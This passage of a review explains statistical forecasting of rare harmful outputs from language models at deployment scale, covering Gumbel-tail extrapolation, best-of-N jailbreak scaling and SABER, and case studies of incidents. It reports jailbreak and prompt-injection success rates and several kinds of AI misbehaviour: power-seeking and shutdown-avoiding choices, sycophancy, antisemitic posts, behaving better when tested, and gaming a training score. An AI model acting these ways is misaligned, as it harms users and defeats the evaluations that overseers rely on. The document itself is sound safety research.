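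They then split each set of 100,000 queries into small groups of 100 to 1,000 to represent the test and large groups of 10,000 to 90,000 to represent the deployment. For aggregate risk, the deployments had up to 500,000 queries.

For comparison, they used a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten. This table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means that a forecast was ten times too high or too low:

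| Quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method performed best on all three measures, but its errors were still large, averaging 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

**Worst-query risk.** Anthropic also reports that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If these are the same forecasts that missed by an average factor of 50, the other 28% missed by an average factor of at least 2,500.

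The study's main result is better, with 86% of forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, falling within a factor of ten. But 100,000 queries per substance are enough for only one test and deployment of that size, so with 19 substances and four models, the 86% probably comes from about 76 forecasts.

The Gumbel-tail method's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.3. With 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000 queries, the method was slightly worse than the baseline. The ten highest scores out of 100 are the top tenth of all queries, which is not a very extreme tail.

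**Underestimates.** For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline probably underestimates so often because ordinary queries dominate its fit and because the tail of a normal distribution falls faster than a straight line.

Anthropic says that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. For this forecast, it should underestimate closer to 63% of the time, which is the chance that the worst of n queries exceeds the level that one query in n exceeds on average. The method underestimated only 34% of the time, so it has a strong tendency to overestimate.

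Schwarzer and Niekum traced part of this tendency to how the method plots the scores. It treats the highest-scoring query out of 1,000 as a 1-in-1,001 query, but that query's true rarity varies from test to test and averages about 1 in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The method therefore plots the top scores too close together in rarity, so the forecast score rises too fast as n grows. If the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast equals the score expected for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one.

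A provider shouldn't treat this as a built-in safety margin. Its size depends on the number of points in the fit, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. A curved tail, or a test that misses a dangerous kind of query, can cancel it.

**Behaviour frequency.** This measure used the probability of a key word in the answer, given the words before it. Forecasts were limited to cases where the share of test queries above the threshold was less than 1 in m, so that the test itself contained no examples. The Gumbel-tail method was off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the baseline by a factor of about 4,500.

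The gap is so large because p rises slowly as queries become rarer. In the worked example, p rises from 2% to 5% only with ten times as many queries. A forecast that is too low by a factor of 2.6 in p is therefore too low by a factor of 10 in frequency, and the baseline's moderate errors in p become very large errors in frequency. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the Gumbel-tail method's error, but a provider usually has only one test set.

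**Aggregate risk.** The researchers used the probability of one exact harmful sentence and forecast from 1,000 test queries. The error grew only slightly with the size of the deployment, from 1.1 orders of magnitude at 10,000 queries to 1.4 at 500,000. But they had to repeat some queries to make deployments larger than 100,000. Those deployments could contain no query worse than the worst of the original 100,000, which made them easier to forecast than their size suggests.

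### Whole replies and misaligned choices

In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word anywhere. They sampled 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 replies per query when very few queries had produced a hit. They left out substances for which an initial 100 queries already included one with a p of 50% or more, because those needed no forecast.

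The forecasts, for deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 queries, were much more accurate. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest p in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. In percentage points, the paper gives the method's average error as 17 in one place and 12 in another.

Part of the improvement is arithmetical. When the true worst-query risk is 80%, a forecast can be too high by at most a factor of 1.25, but when the true risk is one in a billion, a forecast can be far too high or far too low. The deployments were also smaller, at no more than 100 times the size of the test.

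The most practical result is that the method gave warning in 75% of cases where a deployment query reached a p of 50% but no test query had. Anthropic doesn't say how often the method predicted a p above 50% that never occurred, so the 75% alone isn't enough for a provider to judge the warnings.

Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, because a query has no usable score until at least one of its replies is harmful. Anthropic suggests dropping queries early if they're unlikely to be among the top ten, or using importance sampling to estimate p.

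**Choices between two actions.** The researchers also tested behaviour that no user asks for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. The model then answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, it had to say whether it would rather analyse a government agency's existing policies or create new ones. Here p is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned option.

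| Worst-query forecasts | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| All individual questions | 5 points | 12 points |
| Questions where no test prompt reached 50% | 14 points | 18 points |
| Averages and similar scores over ten questions | 7 points | 6 points |

Anthropic emphasises the first row, but a provider mainly needs a forecast in the situation in the second row, where the method's advantage was much smaller. For behaviour frequency, the method's error was 1.05 orders of magnitude, against 4.10 for the baseline. Those tests used short, artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the power-seeking answer may not act that way when it has real tools.

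A provider can also use the method to decide which model should write its test queries. Suppose its budget covers either 50,000 attack queries written by a cheap model or 5,000 written by a better one. It can use a small sample from each to forecast which set will contain the most effective attack. In 223 such comparisons, the forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. A mistake here only wastes some computing power, so the method can be much less reliable than it would need to be for a decision about release.

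### What the original experiments left out

Most of the evidence comes from proxies for harmful answers, such as the probability of one exact sentence. That probability may be far lower than the probability of any harmful answer, and it may rank the queries differently. The tested models date from 2024, and today's models have different safety training, which could change the shape of the tail as well as its height.

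The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, from 100 test queries to 90,000 in deployment. Going from 1,000 test queries to the 456 million messages a year in the suicide example would span 5.7 orders of magnitude. Anthropic argues that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but the distance in this example would be about twice as long, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

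The method gives no uncertainty interval, so a provider that gets a forecast of 2% cannot tell whether 0.1% or 20% is also plausible. The line is fitted to only ten queries, and a small change in its slope can greatly change the forecast. Anthropic lists uncertainty estimates as future work.

Finally, the test and deployment queries always came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new uses for a model. Anthropic suggests that the provider keep forecasting after release, adding real queries to the data as they arrive and using the line to predict how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This would shorten the extrapolation and keep the queries up to date, but it can't help the provider decide whether to release the model.

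### Later tests

Angell and colleagues addressed the proxy problem in 2026. They forecast the risk from queries outside the test using their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful reply, rather than the probability of one exact sentence. They split the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests described earlier, putting a random 30% in the test set and treating the other 70% as the deployment.

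They forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries has a p above a threshold τ:

chance = 1 − F(τ)^n

Here F(τ) is the share of test queries with a p of τ or less. If 1% of the test queries are above the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries is above it is 63%. The forecasts closely matched the results in the deployment set at several thresholds.

This supports using a sample of queries to predict the risk from similar ones, but it doesn't test the Gumbel-tail method. Angell and colleagues didn't fit a line, so their formula can't extrapolate beyond the worst query in the test. If no test query is above τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, even for a billion queries. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set.

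The new queries resembled those already seen, because a random split almost certainly puts some of each request's 25 rewordings on each side. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests. A fairer test of unseen queries would keep all the rewordings of a request on the same side of the split.

An obvious next step is to fit the Gumbel line to better estimates of p. Angell and colleagues suggest this for their estimates, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests it for its own method of estimating rare probabilities. Better estimates would remove the need for a fixed sentence, but if the tail is curved, a straight line still wouldn't fit it.

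Schwarzer and Niekum ran the closest thing to an independent replication. They took 85,601 real English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat's moderation data and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted the line to the ten highest scores out of 44 prompts, made forecasts for several deployment sizes, and repeated this 200 times with new random prompts.

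For each of the eleven models, the median forecast was too low at one or more deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true worst-query risk was 5 to 246 times the median forecast. Forecast error did not consistently rise or fall with model size, although the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had the smallest error and the 27-billion-parameter version had the largest.

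This test is harsh because it uses only 44 prompts, less than half as many as Anthropic's smallest test, and the ten highest-scoring prompts make up almost a quarter of them. Schwarzer and Niekum also report each model's worst result, not its average. But the direction of the errors matters because Anthropic's experiments had suggested that the method usually errs on the high side. A provider can't assume that this will hold for real prompts.

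Larger test samples didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate. In a separate analysis of WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the probability of a harmful word in deployments ten times as large as the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A provider therefore can't correct the forecast by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

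**Making the model easier to forecast.** Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the line fits better. During training, they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model has to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60.

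On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempt also made the forecasts more accurate, but it left the models answering ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A gentler version, tried on only one small model, left it able to answer normally. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

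## Forecasting the success of repeated attempts at one request

The Gumbel-tail method forecasts risk as the number of different queries grows. But someone who wants one particular harmful answer may send the same request repeatedly until the model complies. A forecast for repeated attempts depends on both the average chance of success per attempt and how that chance varies between requests.

ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Measuring it directly at N = 10,000 for 159 requests could take 1.6 million replies, so researchers try to forecast it from a few attempts per request.

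### How success grows with persistence

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, up to 10,000 times, with small random changes each time. A jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's safeguards, and "best of N" means that one success in N attempts is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. With the random changes, it complied at least once with 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

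For most models, the growth roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final success rate.

If each attempt at a request succeeds with chance p, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average of this chance over many requests instead follows a power law if the distribution of p across requests does so near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the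 attempts allowed, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the growth.

### The SABER formula

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the chance of success, p, varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). Near zero, its density is proportional to p^(α − 1), so a smaller α means more requests have a tiny chance of success.

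The method has three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most likely. This calculation allows for the chance variation in each count.
3. Use α to extrapolate from n attempts to N.

For the third step, they average (1 − p)^N over the Beta distribution. The result is the share of requests that still haven't succeeded after N attempts, and for large N it is approximately C × N^(−α), where C depends only on α and β. Dividing the share at N by the share at n removes C and gives the forecast:

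ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose half of the requests succeed within 100 attempts and α = 0.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves the share of requests that haven't succeeded, from 50% at 100 attempts to 25% at 1,000 and 13% at 10,000, so ASR@10,000 is 87%. If α = 0.1, the share falls by only about a fifth with each tenfold increase, and ASR@10,000 is 68%.

A larger α therefore means faster growth. Feng and colleagues write in one sentence that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite.

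Unlike the Gumbel-tail method, SABER gives a confidence interval. If α in the first example were estimated to be between 0.2 and 0.4, the forecast for 10,000 attempts would be between 80% and 92%. This range is too narrow if the Beta distribution is the wrong shape, and it doesn't include any error in the measured ASR@100.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 requests, with three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each one, drew 100 of them at random, and used those to forecast ASR@1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. (Their introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 published errors average 1.66.)

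A simpler estimate had an average error of 12.04 points. It takes each request's observed success rate p̂, calculates 1 − (1 − p̂)^N, and averages the results. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets p̂ = 0, so its estimated chance of success stays at zero however many attempts follow. But a request with a true success chance of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. In the example with ASR@100 = 50%, the simple estimate cannot exceed 50%.

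SABER's average error is small partly because five of the 12 true rates were above 98%, which leaves little room for error. The largest miss was 6 points, with a forecast of 82.5% and a true rate of 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the method tends to underestimate the risk. The test also extrapolated by only a factor of ten.

The choice of judge mattered more than the forecasting error. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, ASR@1,000 was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. SABER forecasts the success rate as measured by a particular judge, including that judge's false positives.

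A tester with a limited budget should usually test more requests before making more attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. But with only the 159 benchmark requests, increasing the attempts per request from 50 to 200 reduced the average error for ASR@1,000 from 2.3 points to 1.3.

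Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already found that a Beta distribution works well for such forecasts. They used recorded attempts at maths problems, coding problems and harmful requests, and forecast success after up to 1,000 attempts from far smaller samples. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from a straight line fitted on logarithmic scales, which sometimes gave success rates above 100%. The points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent evidence. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the later part.

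This supports the fitting step well, though some of the data came from Hughes and colleagues. Kazdan and colleagues also point out that they couldn't measure chances of success below 1 in 10,000, and that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than they studied.

### Why the better attack depends on the number of attempts

Two attack methods can change places as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found this with GPT-4.1-mini, where the method that was weaker on one attempt was ahead by the 15th. The table shows the success rates that their fitted values of α and β imply for those two methods:

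| Attempts per request | Method A (α = 0.16, β = 0.44) | Method B (α = 0.37, β = 2.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

Method A works well on some requests and almost never on many others. Method B has a lower average chance of success, but there are fewer requests on which it almost never works. The fitted curves cross at about 10 attempts instead of 15, but the forecasts for 1,000 attempts are close to the measured 75% and 93%.

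*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attack methods with equal numbers of attempts and also found that their ranking can change as attempts increase. On Llama-3.1-8B, one method had a higher success rate than another after five attempts (60.5% to 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% to 96.0%). A developer who tests only the method that does best on the first attempt may therefore miss the one that is most dangerous when an attacker keeps trying.

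Some published results now give success rates for several numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success against every target, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

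A Beta distribution that matches the first two figures gives 85% for 100 attempts, which is still 22 points too high. This isn't a fair test of SABER, which uses the number of successes for each request. But it means a regulator can't expect a reliable forecast from two overall percentages and should ask for those counts.

### How many attempts reach a given success rate

Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate:

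N = n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − target)]^(1/α)

If ASR@100 is 50%, an attacker would need about 21,000 attempts per request to reach a 90% ASR when α = 0.3, and almost a billion when α = 0.1.

The estimated number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate is much less certain than a forecast of the success rate, because its formula has 1/α in the exponent. If α could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the forecast of ASR@10,000 varies by only 12 percentage points, but the number of attempts needed to reach 90% varies from about 5,600 to 312,000.

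Feng and colleagues published three checks of this formula, each with a target of 95% and 200 attempts per request. The forecasts were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but none of the true numbers was more than 2.5 times the 200 attempts tested, so the checks don't show that a provider can use the formula to determine whether an attacker needs ten thousand attempts or a million.

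### Repeated failures and attackers who learn

The formula assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw with the same chance of success. Sending an identical request 1,000 times at temperature 0 gives far fewer than 1,000 fresh draws, and Hughes and colleagues found that such repeats barely raised the success rate. To check the assumption, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting the number of distinct replies per request divided by the number of attempts. A value near 1 suggests that the draws are fresh, though differently worded refusals also count as distinct.

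A good fit to the curve doesn't prove that the attempts are independent. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives the same kind of growth in two ways, from a mixture of easy and hard problems and from correlated attempts. The two explanations could lead to different forecasts if an attacker finds a way to make the attempts less alike.

Real attackers also learn from their failures. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that adapt to earlier replies, because adapting changes the chance of success from one attempt to the next. A forecast based on random variations of a request would probably be too low for someone who studies each refusal and improves the request, unless an attempt limit or account ban stops them first.

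The attacker may also get better tools. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 pairings of an attacking model with a target model, and finds that more capable models are better attackers. So α describes a particular attack on a particular model, and a provider has to estimate it again when a stronger attacker becomes available. Willison (2026) similarly warns that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach will fail. By the 3/m rule, 6,000 independent failures would put the success chance below about 1 in 2,000 per attempt, but only for attempts like those already made.

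An attacker's odds also improve after a success. When Hughes and colleagues reused prompts that had worked once, the prompts worked again about 20% of the time. An attacker who needed thousands of attempts to find such a prompt would need only about five more, on average, to get another harmful reply. ASR@N leaves out these further replies, so it can't be used to forecast the total number of harmful replies.

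### The shape of the distribution near zero

Forecasts for large N depend mostly on requests whose chance of success is too small to measure in the test. Feng and colleagues checked whether the Beta distribution fitted their data, and it passed in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests had success rates near 0% or 100%. Passing is only weak evidence that the distribution fits the requests that matter most, because chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million both usually produce no successes in the test.

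In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the Beta distribution has the wrong shape. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of the success chance is approximately normally distributed across requests, which makes extremely small chances rarer than under a Beta distribution. As attempts increase, the share of requests that haven't succeeded therefore falls increasingly steeply on a logarithmic plot, whereas under SABER the slope is a constant α.

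Biroli fitted both forecasting models to results from up to 100 variations of each of 400 harmful requests and compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 variations. For two small Qwen models, Biroli's forecasts of the share that hadn't succeeded were off by a factor of about 1.2, while SABER's were off by about 1.7 and 1.9.

That is a clear improvement, but Biroli used 300 replies to each variation, far more data than SABER needs. The gap also matters less when success is near 100%. If 1% of requests haven't succeeded, overestimating that share by a factor of 1.9 gives a forecast of 98.1% success instead of 99%. The shape matters much more for forecasting how many attempts it takes to reach a target.

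The main judge in Biroli's experiment was inaccurate. In a human check, only 14% of the replies it flagged for one model were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. With the stricter judge's labels, Biroli's forecasting model still did better than SABER, so false alarms don't explain its advantage.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a different correction:

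1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here ν plays the role of α, and μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, μ is about 0.001, and nearly every request will have succeeded after 10,000 attempts. In the earlier example, SABER with α = 0.3 would still forecast that 13% had not succeeded by then. Halder and colleagues saw success grow faster than the power law when they used strong attacks on a small Llama model, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the power law.

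Biroli thinks the small number of requests in the test may cause the exponential part. Every test set has a hardest request, and once all the others have succeeded, the curve depends on that one alone and falls exponentially. In Biroli's data, the exponential part began after about 100 attempts for one model, and it began later when the test set had more requests. A provider shouldn't apply that part of the curve to new requests, which may include harder ones.

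Both corrections forecast faster growth in success than SABER does, which is consistent with SABER's tendency to forecast too low. The evidence comes mostly from small open models, so it is too early to replace the Beta distribution with either alternative for large commercial models. Until someone tests the alternatives on those models, a provider could run the forecast with more than one distribution and use the highest result.

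### Requests that never succeed

The opposite error is possible if some requests can't succeed at all. Under a Beta distribution every request has some chance, so SABER's forecast always approaches 100% eventually. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a share π of requests is impossible, for example because a filter always blocks them:

ASR@N = (1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−α))

The success rate then levels off at 1 − π. Suppose again that ASR@100 = 50%, but 30% of requests are impossible and α = 0.3 for the rest. ASR@10,000 would then be 65% instead of 87%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also fits a curve that levels off, but it relates success to the attacker's computing resources instead of the number of attempts.

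A short test can't show whether there is such a ceiling. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate without extra safeguards rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. The attack may be impossible in the coding environment, but by the 3/m rule, 200 independent failures are also compatible with a success chance of up to 1.5% per attempt. SABER can't narrow this down, because it needs some successes to estimate α.

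## How tail forecasts fail and how to detect it

A forecast can fit the test data closely and still be badly wrong about deployment. Most of the causes leave signs that a provider can check for, but some of these signs appear only after release.

### Small changes in slope

Suppose the worst query in a test of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, so −log₁₀ p is 3. Forecasting for 10 million queries means extrapolating over four tenfold steps. If −log₁₀ p shrinks by 25% at each step, it ends at 0.95 and the forecast is 11%. If it shrinks by only 10%, it ends at 1.97 and the forecast is about 1%.

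Ten scores are barely enough to tell these slopes apart. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope fitted to ten scores has a standard error of at least about a third of its value. For the 11% forecast, varying the slope by two standard errors either way gives a range of 0.9% to 36%, before allowing for error in the starting point.

A provider can check a tail forecast by refitting the line to the top 5, 20 and 50 scores, and to random resamples of the test queries. If the forecast varies erratically, the slope is too uncertain to use. If it rises or falls steadily as more scores are included in the fit, the tail is probably curved. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast tends to be too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

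A tail estimate can be unreliable even when the model fits the data well. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored the toxicity of replies from open models and estimated the tail index, a number that describes the tail's shape. The index is zero for an exponential tail (the straight line of the Gumbel-tail method), positive for a heavier one, and negative if the scores have an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per setting, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test at every noise level. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference about 30 times smaller. One warning sign in the pilot was that the 95% intervals for its two values overlapped widely.

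By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index requires, in each group, about 1,570 scores above the threshold, or 31,400 prompts if 5% of scores exceed it. With only ten such scores per group, the smallest detectable difference would be about 1.25, which is larger than the difference between an exponential tail and one so heavy that its average is infinite.

The scale of the scores also matters. Zhou's toxicity scores couldn't exceed 1, and many of the worst replies from one model clustered just below that limit. On this scale the tails looked very heavy, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2, but three of the four models failed the test of fit. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without limits and fitted only the top 1%, all four passed, with indices between −0.18 and 0.

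### Rare kinds of query

The fitted line describes only the kinds of query that were in the test. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 is of a kind that draws a harmful reply half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case nothing about the fitted line would look wrong. Ten million queries would contain about 1,000 of them and produce about 500 harmful replies.

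Such a kind of query can be very narrow. In the juggling problem that Kim and colleagues studied, for example, a single fraction accounted for most of one model's errors. In a larger sample, a few scores would lie far above the line while the rest stayed close to it. By the 3/m rule, the provider would need 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one query of this kind.

A check that takes less work is to sort the test queries by kind, leave out one kind at a time, and see whether a line fitted to the rest predicts the highest scores in the omitted kind. If this fails for kinds the provider knows about, the forecast deserves little trust for unfamiliar kinds.

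### Failures that occur together

Two services each handle a million queries a day and have the same average failure rate. One fails at a steady rate, while the other fails only when it enters a faulty state, which happens on one day in a thousand.

| | Steady rate | Faulty state |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in a million every day | 1 in 1,000 on one day in 1,000 |
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
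| Days with at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of any failure in 30 days | Almost 100% | 3% |
| Failures on a day that has any | Usually 1 or 2 | About 1,000 |

If a provider tests 3 million replies on one day and finds no failures, the 3/m rule puts the rate below 1 in a million. But for the second service, a test on an ordinary day will find no failures, however large it is. To have a 95% chance of including a faulty day, the provider would have to test on about 3,000 days, or more than eight years of daily testing.

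In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update had accidentally added outdated instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI blamed the instructions, so a test of the model with its intended instructions would probably have missed the problem.

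Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, writes that in May of that year Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated prompts. xAI blamed a change by a "rogue employee". Two such episodes in about two months suggest a much higher frequency than one day in a thousand. A provider can estimate this frequency from its record of past incidents, but not by sampling more replies from the model.

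A trial on a small share of traffic can catch a faulty update early, but only if someone is measuring the right behaviour. If 1% of the second service's queries went through the update for a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about ten failures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that rolled out to ChatGPT's users over two days in April 2025. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began a full rollback three days after the rollout finished.

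Smaller faults can go unnoticed in averages. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding agent less capable, though not harmful. Each change affected different traffic at different times, so the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. Anthropic's tests also didn't reproduce the problems at first. One bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour and took over a week to find.

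Providers should count failures separately by day, software version and type of session. If failures are independent and traffic is steady, the variance of the daily counts should be close to their average. If a service averages four failures a day with a variance of 40, its failures are bunching together, unless a change in the judge caused the pattern.

### Changes in what people ask

In the same account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they did a year earlier. A shift like this can raise the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose 1% of queries ask for personal advice, and the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of those and 1 in 10 million of the rest. The average failure rate is about 1.1 in a million. If personal advice grows to 5% of queries, the average rises to about 5.1 in a million.

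If the provider has a separate failure rate for each kind of query, it can update the average whenever the proportions of queries change. This doesn't help with requests that only a new tool makes possible, because the provider has no failure rate for them until it tests them.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested how a change in attacks affects the forecast by drawing the test queries in their password game only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment queries from the others. The squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. Checking that test queries resemble real ones in topic and length is thus not enough to show that a forecast will hold.

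A better check is to score a fresh sample of real queries and compare the number above a chosen score with the number the fitted line predicts. If the line predicts that 1 query in 1,000 will exceed that score, a sample of 10,000 should contain about ten. The probability of finding 25 or more by chance is below 0.0001, so a count that high means the queries, the model or the scoring has probably changed.

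The slope alone can't reveal every change. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) tests a forecast based on a law from earthquake science, under which quakes become rarer by a constant factor with each step in magnitude. For 21 language models, the forecast used errors on easier questions to predict the number of severe errors on harder ones. It was within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only four models and too low for the other 17. The average slope was nearly the same for easy questions (0.92) as for hard ones (0.96). The forecasts were too low mainly because the models made more errors overall on hard questions, an increase that couldn't be predicted from the easy ones.

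### When behaviour in tests isn't representative

A larger test doesn't help if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* warns that a model could also misbehave too rarely for a test to catch it. Every statistical forecast therefore assumes that the model's behaviour in the test is representative of its behaviour in use.

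The evidence that GPT-5.2 rarely recognised replayed chats as tests supports this assumption for one model and one kind of test. The most direct check is to compare failure rates in the test and in real use on the same kind of traffic. A gap doesn't prove that the model recognised the test. Differences in software, for example, probably caused most of the 21-fold forecasting error for calculator hacking.

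Training can also make a test less representative if the model learns to do well on the score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score was the probability that the first word-piece of the reply was the password, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The version without their training leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word-piece. The trained versions did not leak it in any of the sampled replies. A provider can check for the same problem with at least one measure that is never used in training.

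### Scoring forecasts when underestimates cost more

The average errors reported for the Gumbel-tail method count a forecast ten times too low as no worse than one ten times too high. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty with an adjustable difference between the two:

penalty = q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = q to t = p

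Here q is the true rate and p is the estimate. The setting α controls how much more an underestimate costs, and ε is a very small number that keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor q^(α − 2) makes a tenfold error cost about the same whether the true rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. With ε small enough to ignore, the penalties for a tenfold error are:

| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
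|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

The choice of α can determine which method has the lower penalty. Suppose method A's forecasts are always ten times too high and method B's are always five times too low. At α = 1.5, B has the lower penalty (1.37, against 2.96 for A), but at α = 2, A has the lower penalty (1.40, against 2.39 for B).

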